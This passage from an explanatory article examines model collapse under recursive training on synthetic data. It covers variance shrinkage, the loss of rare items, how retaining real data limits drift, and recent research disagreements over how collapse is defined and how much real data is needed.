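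Suppose each generation fits a normal distribution to 100 samples from the previous one. The average squared distance from the sample mean underestimates the variance by 1 percent on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. The expected variance is 37 percent of the original after 100 generations and below 1 percent after 500. Correcting the bias keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still shrinks towards zero in almost every run. This happens because random gains and losses in variance multiply, so a 20 percent gain followed by a 20 percent loss leaves 96 percent. The average over many runs stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few of them.

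Rare items disappear in a similar way. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. If the next model gives that word probability zero, the word never reappears.

Keeping the original data limits this drift. The table shows the error variance of the fitted mean when each generation adds n new samples, with n large. Values are multiples of the error variance after one generation of real data.

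| Training data | Error variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | About 100 |
| 90 percent latest output, 10 percent fresh real data | 5.3 |
| Original data plus all later output | 1.6 |
| The same total amount of data, all real | 0.01 |

In the third row, generation t moves the mean by only 1/t of its new sampling error. The variances therefore add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). This is another case of the condition that squared step sizes have a finite sum.

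Accumulating data slows the correction of errors in the first model. Hardt calculates how fast fresh real data removes such an error, ignoring sampling noise. If each round trains only on 10 percent fresh data and 90 percent output from the latest model, the error falls tenfold in 22 rounds. If the pool keeps everything and grows in those proportions, the error falls roughly as t^(−0.1), so reducing it tenfold requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 10¹⁰. In the first scheme, the fresh share may shrink over time, but the shares, like step sizes, must have an infinite sum for the error to fall to zero.

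### Does mixing in real data prevent collapse?

Researchers agree that replacing all data in every generation is harmful, but they disagree about how quickly the harm grows. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower bound on the harm, and this bound grows with the square of the number of generations. The bound seems too strong. With a million samples per generation and one dimension, it implies an expected total variation distance of at least 0.63 after 20,000 generations, while adding up the sampling errors directly gives less than 0.1.

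It is less clear whether mixing real and synthetic data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some work in which accumulating data makes the test error level off, and other work arguing that it only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

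Estimating an average shows how even a small share of synthetic data could matter. If a generator's mean is wrong by one standard deviation, a 0.1 percent share of its output shifts the overall mean by a thousandth of a standard deviation, however large the dataset. Beyond about a million samples, this bias exceeds the sampling error, and adding more data with the same synthetic share hardly reduces the total error. But the bias doesn't grow from one generation to the next unless the generator gets worse.

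Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as collapse, a term that researchers use inconsistently, according to *Context Collapse*. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the retrained model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the accumulating model in the table has collapsed, because its error variance is about 160 times as high as with real data alone. It has not collapsed if the term means that errors grow without limit.

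Researchers also disagree about how much real data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites error bounds from 2025 that require a non-negligible share of real data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a criterion under which repeatedly fitting a normal distribution, without treating real and generated samples differently, avoids collapse even as the real share goes to zero. Hardt's condition on the sum of fresh shares agrees with this. Both results concern idealised training, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* also lists errors from models that can't represent the true distribution and from imperfect training. Keeping old data reduces sampling error but doesn't remove these two kinds of error.

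Experiments differ in what they keep from earlier generations. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds a new batch of real data in each generation but has the model regenerate the entire previous dataset, so no earlier real data remains. It counts the generations until performance falls below a threshold. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps all earlier data, restarts from the same base model each time, and has a strong labeller supply verified answers to the synthetic questions. The labeller adds information from outside the loop, so success in this setup doesn't show that a model can safely learn from its own unchecked answers.
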